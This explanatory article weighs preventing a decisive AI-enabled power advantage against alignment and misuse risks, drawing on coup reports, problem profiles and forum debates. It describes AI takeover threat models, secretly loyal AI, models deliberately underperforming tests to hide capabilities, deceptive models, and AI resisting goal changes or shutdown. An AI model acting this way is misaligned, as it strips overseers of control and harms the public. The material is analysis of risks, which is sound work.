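# Should preventing a decisive AI advantage come before specific technical risks?

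## What a decisive advantage is, and what giving it priority would mean

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means of power large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Some strategists think the first aim of AI policy should be to stop anyone from getting one. Others would first try to make AI systems do what their makers intend, because a system that does not could take control for itself, whoever owned it. Others hope the lead will go to someone who would use it well. The order of these priorities matters because money, researchers and political attention are scarce, and because a measure against one of these dangers can make another worse.

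### Decisive advantages, leads and singletons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. By his definition, which Mateusz quotes in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, the holder has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The holder has a decisive advantage even if it never uses it to dominate the world. The advantage is also relative to the holder's contemporaries. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the EA Forum's online reference work, points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today. The entry also distinguishes domination from destruction, since a state with a large nuclear arsenal can threaten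 to destroy its rivals without being able to rule them.

A lead is the distance between the most capable AI developer and the next, in months or in capability, and most leads are far from decisive. As evidence, Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. His more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where at most a few hundred people with Stone Age tools have violently turned away outsiders. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Mateusz acknowledges, no industrial state has had much to gain there. His standard for a decisive advantage is also stricter than Bostrom's, because he asks whether a state could impose its values without causing morally unacceptable harm. An actor willing to kill a great many people would need a smaller advantage.

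Mateusz separates several claims that people tend to treat as one. The first is that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage. The second is that the United States could gain that advantage soon enough to justify the investment, and the third is that the world would be better if it did. Someone could accept all three and still doubt that pursuing the advantage is wise, given how rivals might react.

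Market dominance is much weaker than a decisive advantage. A company that sold most of the world's AI services could set prices and squeeze out competitors, but it would still answer to a government's courts, tax collectors and police. Present concentrations of wealth also fall far short of world domination. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for a careers-advice organisation, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1%.

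Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favour one another. A singleton can contain as much variety as a liberal state does.

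A decisive advantage need not produce a singleton. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it may have been able to impose a world government by force, but it did not try. A singleton can also form without anyone first gaining a decisive advantage, for instance by agreement. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. One reason he gives for wanting one is that, if set up in advance, it could stop a single state or elite from gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it against the rest of humanity. So someone who wants to prevent a decisive advantage might want to build a singleton. The risk is that everyone would then depend on a single system. People can emigrate from a bad state and its neighbours can overtake it, but neither could happen with a bad singleton.

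### Who could hold one

A decisive advantage could be held by a state, the most familiar candidate, and much of the writing about an AI race concerns the United States and China. An AI company could also hold one if its systems were far enough ahead of everyone else's. The holder could instead be a head of government or a small group that personally controls a state's or company's AI systems, with no parliament, court or board able to check them. Finally, it could be an AI system acting for itself.

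These candidates face different obstacles. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes through a company leader alone total about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. nonplus says the figures are largely gut estimates, so the reason for the ranking is more useful than the exact numbers.

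It can be unclear whether a human or an AI holds power. A president who follows AI advice on every question, and can no longer judge that advice, holds power only in a limited sense. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of informal research notes, therefore treats human and AI power as two ends of a spectrum. A second spectrum runs from deliberate power-seeking to unplanned concentration. The notes also raise the possibility, which the word "concentration" does not cover, that power could pass to a large number of AI systems, with no single system in control and no humans sharing power.

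### The technical risks

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what the people directing it intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so a system may do well in every test and still act on goals that nobody chose. The outcome people fear most is AI takeover, in which misaligned systems take control from all humans. Alignment does not guarantee good behaviour, because an aligned system would faithfully serve a would-be dictator. This makes human takeover possible, in which a person or small group uses obedient AI to take control from everyone else. Hadshar observes that doubts about alignment might even hold such people back, since the AI could turn on them.

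Misuse is harm that people do with a system that works as they ask. The standard worries are weapons and cyberattacks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists novel weapons of mass destruction, bioweapons and cyber operations that could disable a country's ability to retaliate. It notes that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI already treat some of these as red lines in their voluntary commitments. A coup carried out with AI is also misuse, strictly speaking, but it belongs with concentration of power because the danger of a coup grows when only a few people have powerful AI, whereas the danger from home-made bioweapons grows as more people get it.

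Oversight fails when the people formally in charge cannot see, understand or correct what AI systems are doing. They may lack the expertise, or the decisions may come too fast for anyone to review. The blogger Zvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that humans have lost control if they hold it in name but cannot exercise it. In this debate, "specific technical risks" usually means failures of oversight, misalignment, and misuse for weapons or cyberattack.

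An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI. Human ability would no longer limit the pace of research, and each improvement would help produce the next. In the simplest model, a system's capability *I* grows at a rate proportional to itself, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, which gives exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2/*k*. If improvements became easier to find as the system got better, growth would be faster than exponential. If they became harder to find quickly enough, the explosion would die out. Chips and energy could also become the bottleneck, though some of the experts surveyed by Amadori and colleagues expect AI to ease that constraint too. An explosion would leave less time to find and fix misalignment, and it might widen a small lead, so it worries both people who prioritize alignment and people who prioritize preventing concentration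 of power.

### From AI capability to political power

An organisation can have the best AI without being in charge. Hadshar separates the power to get things done from the power to make political decisions, and AI affects the first kind before the second. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders of organisations that large have to persuade many people that the work is at least acceptable. An organisation with a big enough AI workforce would not have to, and if it also replaced its own staff, a few executives or officials could direct all of it.

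A decisive advantage is concentrated capability. Extreme power concentration means that a very small group makes the important decisions and nobody can check or remove them. Hadshar describes three ways concentrated capability could lead to extreme power concentration, and expects them to reinforce each other.

The most direct route is a power grab. Military AI might obey one official instead of the law, or it might have a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group. An outsider might also hack it. A group with a large enough advantage in AI labour might not need existing forces, because it could build its own in secret or persuade others to give way.

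A company or country could also gain a decisive advantage more slowly, through wealth. Governments today depend on taxes from productive workers. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. In the extreme case, a company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI might economically outgrow the rest of the world combined.

The remaining route depends on people being misled or uninformed. AI advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them, and secrecy or the speed of events could keep the public from noticing what was happening until it was too late to organise. Elections could continue throughout. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which published her profile, Hadshar imagines voters choosing whichever candidate offers the best material benefits while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment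 and shapes what people believe.

People who hold power now will fight to keep it, and the law, elections, scattered wealth and armed force, and access to information all limit what any one actor can do. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* raises the concern that losing one of these checks makes it easier to lose the others. Even a group that took complete control of a country in a coup could lack a decisive strategic advantage, because no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions in the world today. A democracy could have such an advantage while its voters and courts still restrained its leaders, though this would reassure its own citizens more than people elsewhere.

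### Three meanings of "priority"

Saying that preventing a decisive advantage should come first might mean that such an advantage carries a larger expected loss than specific technical risks, where expected loss is the probability of each outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. It might instead mean that the next researcher or dollar would avert more of the loss here than if spent on those risks, which depends on how many people already work on the problem and whether anything they try is effective. Or it might be a rule that preventing a decisive advantage takes precedence when a measure serves one aim and damages the other.

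Suppose a donor estimates the expected loss from misalignment at 20 units and the expected loss from concentrated power at 10. Many people already work on misalignment, so she thinks another million dollars would reduce that loss by only 0.01, while the same sum would reduce the loss from concentrated power, a neglected problem, by 0.1. She gives the money to preventing concentration, though she still believes misalignment is the bigger danger. If someone then proposed merging all AI projects into one, to remove the pressure to cut corners on safety, she would need to weigh how much the merger would change each risk, regardless of which cause she had funded.

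The organisation Hadshar writes for rates power-seeking AI takeover as its top problem. She knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, and thinks working on it is probably the best option for those well placed to help. But she advises most people only to bear the risk in mind for now, because clumsy efforts could backfire. She is undecided about conflicts between addressing the two problems, because a sole developer would face less pressure to skimp on safety, but the race to become that developer could increase the danger.

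### The main positions

Those who put concentration first want to keep any person, company or state from gaining power that nobody else can check. Those who put alignment first think it matters little who builds superintelligence until people can control it. Advocates of racing want the United States and other democracies to reach a commanding lead before their rivals do. Opponents want states to stay out of the race because they expect it to end in war, loss of control or concentrated power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that humans could lose their influence bit by bit as AI replaces their labour and judgement, without anyone seizing power. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone military dominance over the world or causing human extinction.

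## The case that concentration of AI power matters most

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, argues that an AI capable of taking over a country for itself could also do it for a person. The forum post that announced the report, *AI-enabled coups*, compares the two dangers step by step. Both start with people developing superhuman AI. In an AI takeover, the AI is misaligned and wants power, and it seizes power for itself, while in a human takeover, a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them. Both need the same capabilities and exploit the same weaknesses, such as poor computer security or an army that runs on software.

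The comparison is limited because misalignment would be an accident of training, whereas a coup needs someone who wants power enough to risk attempting one. Davidson and colleagues don't say how common such people are. They think the most plausible culprit starts out wanting much less than control of a whole country, and might go further out of ambition, ideology or a belief that holding back would lead to catastrophe.

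A coup of this kind could happen even if developers fail to solve alignment. A misaligned system that hid its goals could win a plotter's trust, and the coup might succeed at first, before the AI took power for itself. Only obvious misalignment would be likely to deter plotters.

The report is about AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Its estimate of how many copies one company could run is based on a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Because the copies would work around the clock, they would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people.

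The world employs the equivalent of about 20 million people full-time in research and development. The authors conclude that a company could put orders of magnitude more labour into military research than the world does today. That doesn't hold at the bottom of their range, but they expect the true figure to be nearer the top or above it, since AI would probably find ways to make itself more efficient.

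### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

The report identifies three things that would make a coup more likely. One is that AI systems in the army, the government or an AI company might openly obey whoever is in charge. This would not happen by default, because courts, journalists and staff would press for systems that follow the law. But a president who is commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to want military robots to obey him. In one of the report's scenarios, the robots learn to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when they conflict. It is also hard to specify the right behaviour in advance, for example in a constitutional crisis where the authorities disagree about what is legal. In a war, a government might deploy the robots before anyone had worked this out.

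Another danger is secret loyalty. Suppose a chief executive has replaced the company's researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Defence contractors might eventually use those systems to design weapons. Even a careful inspection by the army might miss any loyalty built into the weapons, because the AI systems would have put great effort into hiding it.

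Researchers had already trained models to deceive users when the report came out in April 2025, but the deception was crude and easy to detect. Detection will improve too, and the training data might reveal a secret loyalty. But Davidson and colleagues worry that inspectors will have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or won't have access to the training data.

Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest systems. The authors expect fewer organisations to stay at the frontier, since the cost of developing a leading model was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and a government might merge the remaining projects in the name of security. nonplus considers an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company one of the two largest routes to extreme concentration. The computing power needed to reach any given level of performance was also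 falling about threefold a year, which helps followers reach the level the leaders had a year or two earlier, but not the leaders' current level.

Access could narrow inside an organisation as well. AI companies have had to let many employees use their strongest models, because those employees do the research. Once AI does the research, only the leadership would need access. The leadership could also have a model deliberately underperform in tests to hide its capabilities from outsiders.

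Each of these dangers makes the others worse. Openly loyal AI researchers could build secret loyalties into later systems. A president with sole access to the best AI adviser could ask it which military systems would obey an illegal order and how to phrase the order to get them to comply.

A coup might not need a large force. Sixty soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten were enough for Ghana's coup of 1981, because other troops stayed out of the way. These cases are weak evidence about mature democracies, where coups almost never happen. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, but AI could undermine that expectation. In another of the report's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser for strategy. A group of officers with no robot soldiers hacks the adviser, which then tells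 everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

### Why rulers have needed other people

The report's underlying argument is that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. One of its examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office instead of carrying out the order. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the outcry did Nixon lasting damage.

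AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation before, during and after a coup. A plotter would not have to recruit soldiers, who might refuse or report him. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force if machines did the work. Dictators normally have to keep their generals and police chiefs content, but with AI they could replace them, including the ones who helped them take power.

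Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, makes the same argument in its document on how Claude should behave. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have always needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic itself asks. This could restore some of the old check, but only while the training works and nobody with access to the model trains the refusal out of it. A million copies of one model also differ from a million soldiers as a check because the copies tend to make the same decision, so a false story that fooled one would probably fool them all.

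None of this happens until machines can do these jobs and institutions let them. Hadshar cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who put the chance of a G20 country fielding a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030 at 30%, and that would be a much smaller step than replacing an army.

### Routes that need no coup

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours covers a wider range of routes to concentrated power than the coup report, including some in which nobody breaks the law. She illustrates them with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029, its systems learn to do AI research as well as humans. The US government fears China, so it merges all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

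By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president tries to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and he gives up. Citizens who ask their AI assistants about the merger hear that it is in the national interest. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to.

The story shows how the company could gain influence because the government depends on it, while the people who might object get their information from its products. Because it is a story, it does not show that any of this is likely.

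Wealth alone could have a similar effect if one country or company kept growing faster than everyone else. An actor that starts with half the world's output needs to become 99 times as large as the rest combined to hold 99% of it. The time this takes is ln 99, about 4.6, divided by the difference in growth rates. If that difference is 20 percentage points a year, it takes 23 years, and at 50 points it takes about nine. But Hadshar points out that the actor would have to reach half the world's output, give up some of the gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and accept the risk of setting a precedent that its own factions could later follow. She also considers a head start in space, where the first to arrive might claim resources and defend them indefinitely, though someone who left later with faster probes might overtake them.

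Kulveit and colleagues describe a process with no Apex. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they depended on human participation. As AI becomes cheaper than human labor, managers and officials come under pressure to use fewer people, and those who resist lose out to those who don't. Companies that profit from the change can then spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. This might leave a small group in charge, or no human at all.

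Hadshar ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems because it could affect almost everyone, might be very hard to undo, and gets little attention. As of September 2025, she knew of only one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million. She also sees some reason for hope, because most people who are powerful today would lose out if a small group took over.

She advises most people only to keep the risk in mind for now, because there are few jobs in the area, few proven solutions, and a danger that efforts could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble in which each side tries to grab power first. A measure that weakens one contender may also strengthen another. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a chief executive harder but might make one by a government official easier.

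In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the profile, Hadshar acknowledges that the subject is unsettled. Researchers disagree about whether to worry more about deliberate power grabs or economic forces, and whether to worry more about company leaders or heads of state. She found surprisingly little analysis of how AI might erode people's ability to understand what is happening, though she suspects this erosion could be the point at which everything else becomes hard to stop. She finds common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor the most persuasive reasons to think concentration would be bad, but calls this reasoning "very woolly".

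### Concentration as the central variable

People who put concentration first make a stronger claim than that it is one serious danger among several. They think that who controls AI largely determines how everything else goes. Their argument combines five premises:

1. Power can become extremely concentrated whether or not developers solve alignment.
2. Obedient AI makes this easier, so progress on alignment could increase the danger.
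3. Concentration of power needs less capable AI than human extinction does.
4. Whoever holds the power will make every later choice, including how carefully to develop AI.
5. Very few people are working on the problem.

Concentration of human power matters most if alignment goes reasonably well. A small group could also take power with misaligned AI, but if that AI is strong enough to take over, the group will not stay in charge for long, and spreading power among more people would not by itself have saved anyone. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment will fail should therefore give concentration of power less weight than someone who thinks the chance is 10%.

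The claim that obedience helps a would-be dictator is hard to dispute, but it applies only to AI that does whatever its operator wants. An AI that reliably refused illegal orders would also be an achievement of alignment research, and it would make a coup harder.

Whether concentrating power requires less capable AI than an AI takeover depends on the route. Using profits from AI to buy political influence doesn't require anything close to superintelligence. But the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe involve AI that surpasses the best human experts, which is about what an AI would need to take over by itself. So the premise is most convincing for milder forms of concentration, which courts, elections and competitors also have the best chance of reversing.

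The winners would make every later choice, which is a good reason to worry more about concentration than about harms a society can recover from, such as most cyberattacks. But it is a poor reason for ranking concentration above misalignment, because humans would also make none of the important choices after an AI takeover or human extinction.

The shortage of people working on the problem is relevant to where the next researcher should go, but it doesn't show which danger is larger. The danger is no longer obscure. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named concentration of power alongside loss of control over alignment. But naming a risk is much easier than reducing it, and Altman runs one of the companies that people worry about. In a comment on *New 80k problem profile*, a member of a grantmaking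 team at the funder Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, rated the risk as equal to or greater than AI takeover and hoped to see ten times as many people usefully working on it by 2027.

*AI-enabled coups* argues that coups would deserve more work even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on them. A commenter replied that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build AI. If human takeover destroyed 10% of the future's value and AI takeover destroyed all of it, human takeover would be better in expectation whenever the chance of AI takeover was otherwise above 10%.

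Another participant answered that the risks of human takeover and AI takeover are connected. If an AI seizes a country and then hands it to the plotter, alignment is probably going well, and AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 30% overall but only 5% in the cases where a coup would succeed. In those cases the coup would lose 10% of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 5%. The participant conceded, though, that anyone who thinks human takeover is much less bad than AI takeover has to check how each measure against coups affects the chance of AI takeover.

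### Simulating the response to concentration

A March 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong went further and said that concentration of power is probably a greater near-term risk than misalignment. Its author agrees with Hadshar about the danger but thinks most analyses underestimate how badly society will respond, and built a simulation to make that point.

In the model, the AI companies' share of power grows with their lead in capability, their market share and the value of the human labour they replace. A multiplier sets how much a lead in AI research builds on itself. The public becomes alarmed about a year and a half after unemployment becomes visible, and legislation takes another two and a half years. Meanwhile the companies use their growing power to influence lawmakers and regulators, which the author calls elite capture. The force of society's response is then

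net reaction = policy strength × (1 − elite capture).

For instance, if laws are at half their possible strength and elite capture is at 80%, the net reaction is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. In this model, a government can pass laws and appear to be acting while the companies face almost no real constraint.

The crisis comes when the companies hold 60% of power, in about 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how quickly AI replaces workers. In every scenario the net reaction is below 8% by then. The author concludes that intervention could still work only until around 2027.

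Much of this follows from the input numbers. The author acknowledges that the 60% threshold is their own choice. The 2027 deadline is the 2031 crisis date minus two delays that add up to four years, so a crisis in 2041 would move the deadline to 2037. The author expects the dates to be off by perhaps three to five years, but changing the assumption about jobs moves the crisis by ten years.

The weak response is also nearly an assumption. Elite capture grows exponentially up to a ceiling, which limits the net reaction. If the ceiling were 92%, the net reaction could not exceed 8% once capture reached it, however strong the laws. The author based the growth of capture on spending figures, such as a sevenfold rise in OpenAI's lobbying spending between 2023 and 2024. Those figures show that companies are trying harder to influence politicians, but not how often they succeed. The author also says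 the net reaction could turn negative, which the formula does not allow if both quantities stay between 0 and 1.

### Whether a constant lead in months implies divergence

One argument is that a company slightly ahead today is improving faster than its competitors, so the gap must widen. The evidence cited is from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found in March 2025 that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete was doubling about every seven months.

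That does not imply a widening relative gap. Suppose the leader's capability is *I*(*t*) = *I*₀e^(*kt*) and the follower reaches each level *τ* months later. The ratio of their capabilities is *I*(*t*)/*I*(*t* − *τ*) = e^(*kτ*), which is constant. With a doubling time of seven months, a company six months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival can, and it will have the same relative advantage next year. The absolute difference grows, but only in proportion to both companies' capabilities.

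For the ratio to grow, either the leader has to improve faster than the follower or progress has to speed up for everyone. There is evidence that progress is speeding up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-month lead is worth a factor of 3.2. If growth became faster than exponential, the same six-month lead would be worth a larger factor over time. In the simplest case, capability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*) and rises without limit as the date *T* approaches. A six-month lead is then worth a factor of 2 when *T* is six months away and a factor of 7 when it is one month away. The author may therefore be right that a small lead will become a large one, but a steady doubling time is not evidence for it.

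### Four objections to the forecast

The author thinks the strongest objection is that democracies have broken up concentrated power before, as the United States did with Standard Oil and AT&T. The author replies that people could still strike and boycott while they organised against those companies, whereas with AI, the mass unemployment that alerts the public would also take away its bargaining power. This is the most original part of the argument, but it leaves out power that does not come from work. Governments would still have courts and police, and voters could act before losing their jobs if they saw the danger. The simulation excludes this early action by making public alarm depend on unemployment.

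Growing corporate influence might also provoke opposition from populists, small businesses and foreign governments. The author agrees, but doubts that such a coalition could win and change the law before the companies became strong enough to stop it. That doubt depends on the same uncertain dates as the rest of the forecast.

The author concedes more to the objection that rivalry between the United States and China could keep any one actor from getting too far ahead, and admits that the model gives this rivalry too little weight. But the author argues that power could still become concentrated inside each bloc, and that two such blocs might be almost as bad as one. Open weights let anyone download and run a model, but the author argues that they don't spread the chips, data, customers and capital needed to profit from it on a large scale.

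The author puts the chance of what the post calls stable autocracy within 20 years at 55–65%, and gives rough probabilities for what might prevent it: 15% for competing autocracies, 10% for a sudden public awakening, 10% for physical limits on AI and 15% for successful early reform. These add up to 50%, so unless some of them overlap, they leave only 50% for stable autocracy, which is less than the author's estimate.

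The definition of that outcome is also broad. It requires that ten or fewer entities control more than 60% of the world's effective economic power, and that their control be self-reinforcing and impossible to reverse democratically. Five American companies and five Chinese ones could meet it while competing fiercely with each other, without any of them having a decisive strategic advantage.

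## The case that alignment must come first

A dictator who relies on AI has to be able to direct it. People who put alignment first doubt that anyone could direct a superintelligence built with today's methods. If a company built one that pursued its own goals, the AI would hold the decisive advantage, and it would no longer matter how far ahead the company had been or which country it was in.

*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* explains this as a difference between tools and agents. A tool gives its user power, but the paper argues that AI will do so less and less as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, and will absorb power instead. People might still control a superintelligence if its developers could prove mathematically that it behaves as specified and expanded its abilities gradually, but they would have to reverse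 nearly all their current priorities to do this.

If the argument is right, it limits how likely permanent human rule through superintelligence can be:

P(human rule) = P(alignment works) × P(human rule, given that alignment works).

If the last factor is 23%, as nonplus estimated, someone who gives alignment a 10% chance of working would put the overall chance at about 2%, and raising the chance for alignment to 90% would raise the overall chance to about 21%.

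The disagreement is at least as old as OpenAI, which launched in December 2015 hoping to spread the benefits of AI widely. That month, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) imagined a Dr. Good who discovers how to build a superintelligence but waits until he has tested it for safety. If he has published his findings, a Dr. Amoral can download them and switch one on without waiting. Sharing AI research protects against monopoly if progress is slow and AI is easy to control. If either condition fails, sharing lets the most careless person switch on a superintelligence before anyone has made it safe.

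### What a ruler would have to ask for

A dialogue on the EA Forum, based on at least two real conversations, considers the problem from the ruler's side. Norm fears that a few technologists will build a superintelligence and use it to rule the world forever. Joe agrees that AI already helps with surveillance, censorship and the concentration of wealth, but he thinks permanent rule through superintelligence is very unlikely.

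Suppose a billionaire builds a superintelligence and tells it to make Mars habitable. The project needs vast resources, and an AI that follows the order literally might take them from Earth. The billionaire could add that it must not use up the Earth, or must leave people enough to live comfortably, but the AI would still have to decide how much is enough. Even much longer instructions would leave some decisions to the AI.

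Norm suggests that the AI could do what its owner meant instead. It would then have to know whether the owner would accept the loss of California's redwoods, or half of them, to reach Mars a few months sooner, and how much risk and lawbreaking he would accept if people tried to stop it. It could ask him about every choice, which would slow it down enormously, or it could predict his answers. A superintelligence might predict most of them well. But some consequences would horrify him only when he saw them, so it would need an extremely detailed model of him.

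Even with a perfect model, the AI would have to decide which version of its owner to serve, because people contradict themselves, answer differently depending on how a question is put, and change over the years. Each conversation with the AI would also change him a little. If it obeyed every order, including one he gave while drunk and would later regret, it would destroy things he cared about. It would also have a reason to steer him towards wanting things that were easy to provide, and Joe expects such an owner to end up under the AI's control.

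To avoid this, the AI would have to care about the kind of person its owner would want to become. Norm recognises this as coherent extrapolated volition, an old proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, though the proposal was for an AI serving all of humanity rather than one man. Joe grants that an AI might indulge its owner's whims without ruining him, but thinks such an AI would be very hard to build on purpose. He expects the owner to die along with everyone else in the vast majority of attempts.

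Joe worries about concentrated power if researchers solve alignment completely. He suspects it might be harder to make an AI serve one person than everyone, but accepts that anyone who could make it serve everyone could probably make it serve one person. Some rulers would want the AI to serve everyone equally. An average person cares about family and friends, who care about others in turn, so the result might not be totally awful, though it would still be a terrible waste. A cruel ruler would be a disaster. Joe still considers alignment far more pressing because he thinks most current paths end in death before anyone gets to rule, and that good governance and a better understanding of AI could solve the problem of concentrated power.

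The dialogue makes a stronger case that a ruler would face difficulties than that they would kill him. Felling the redwoods against his wishes would be a great loss, but he would survive it. Joe's conclusion also requires the claim that, with a superintelligence, a near miss is usually fatal.

### Why the AI might not follow the order at all

The dialogue is mainly about choosing the right goal for an AI, which researchers call outer alignment. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the AI to adopt that goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied alignment for two decades, considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to its views, argues that developers aren't even close to causing the kind of disaster where someone gets exactly what they wished for, because they have no way to make a superintelligence grant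 wishes.

MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that like sugar and fat. Those tastes led our ancestors to good food, but now they lead people to junk food. Similarly, an AI might learn a goal that leads to the intended behavior during training but to different behavior later.

The same ability that makes an AI useful would make it dangerous if it had a wrong goal. An AI that can finish long, difficult projects has to keep finding ways around obstacles, much as the chess program Stockfish adapts to whatever its opponent does. People who try to change the AI's goals or shut it down are obstacles too. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon, so they want governments to halt AI development.

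The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks because evolution had no foresight and could not inspect its results, while developers can change the training and try again. MIRI argues that this works only while the AI is weak enough to correct. Some problems might first appear in a system that can resist correction, and developers would have to get that system right on the first attempt.

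Carlsmith (2021) makes an older and more cautious version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. It has six premises about the period up to 2070. The first two are that people will be able to build AI agents that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks, and that they will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The fourth and fifth are that some misaligned agents will seek power, doing perhaps a trillion dollars of damage, and that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost control. The sixth is that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

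Carlsmith thinks some misaligned systems pose no threat to humanity. An AI that runs a power grid might wrongly cut off one town during storms, which could do serious harm even though the AI isn't seeking power. The danger comes from agents that plan, because they may seek money, computing power and influence, which help with almost any goal. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world and rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps. This shows how an AI can learn to acquire resources as a means to something else. OpenAI wasn't trying to prevent this behavior, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training could.

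Carlsmith estimated the overall chance of catastrophe at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% the following year. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can give a low total even when each premise is fairly likely. If each of his six premises had a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the total would be 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Companies now sell AI agents and compete to improve them, so the first two premises look much more likely than they did in 2021. Treating those two as certain would raise the total to 0.6⁴, or 13%. To reach 90% with six premises, each would have to be more than 98% likely on average. MIRI's figure is higher partly because it is for a world where governments do little, but also because MIRI is much more confident that alignment will fail.

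### Whether weaker AI is enough

A commenter on the dialogue replied that concentrating power does not require superintelligence. Mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted policing could keep a totalitarian regime stable, and the commenter thinks these all require weaker AI than causing human extinction would. If so, a dictator could take power long before misaligned AI was capable of removing him.

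The reply is persuasive about timing. Surveillance software can make many mistakes and still frighten people out of organising, and Joe concedes at the start of the dialogue that AI could serve oppression this way. But he is talking about permanent rule over the world. Weaker AI might make a government impossible to overthrow from within without enabling it to conquer other countries that have similar AI.

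Such a regime could also lose power to a superintelligence it built without solving alignment. If it chose not to build one, it would have to make sure that no other country did either. So a dangerous concentration of power could well come first, but a regime that wanted to last indefinitely would still need either alignment or a worldwide halt on building superintelligence.

An older LessWrong post makes a similar argument about misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm. The author objected that a 15% estimate of existential risk from misalignment holds only if humanity first gets past the misuse of weaker systems. In the comments, the author put the true risk from misalignment well below 5%, which requires less than a one-in-three chance that humanity reaches the alignment problem with its danger undiminished. The author argued that misuse might destroy us first or slow AI research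 down, and that work on preventing misuse might make alignment easier. One reader replied that misuse could spare humanity the alignment problem only if it were itself an existential catastrophe, and doubted that weaker AI could cause one.

### Alignment that is good enough for a ruler

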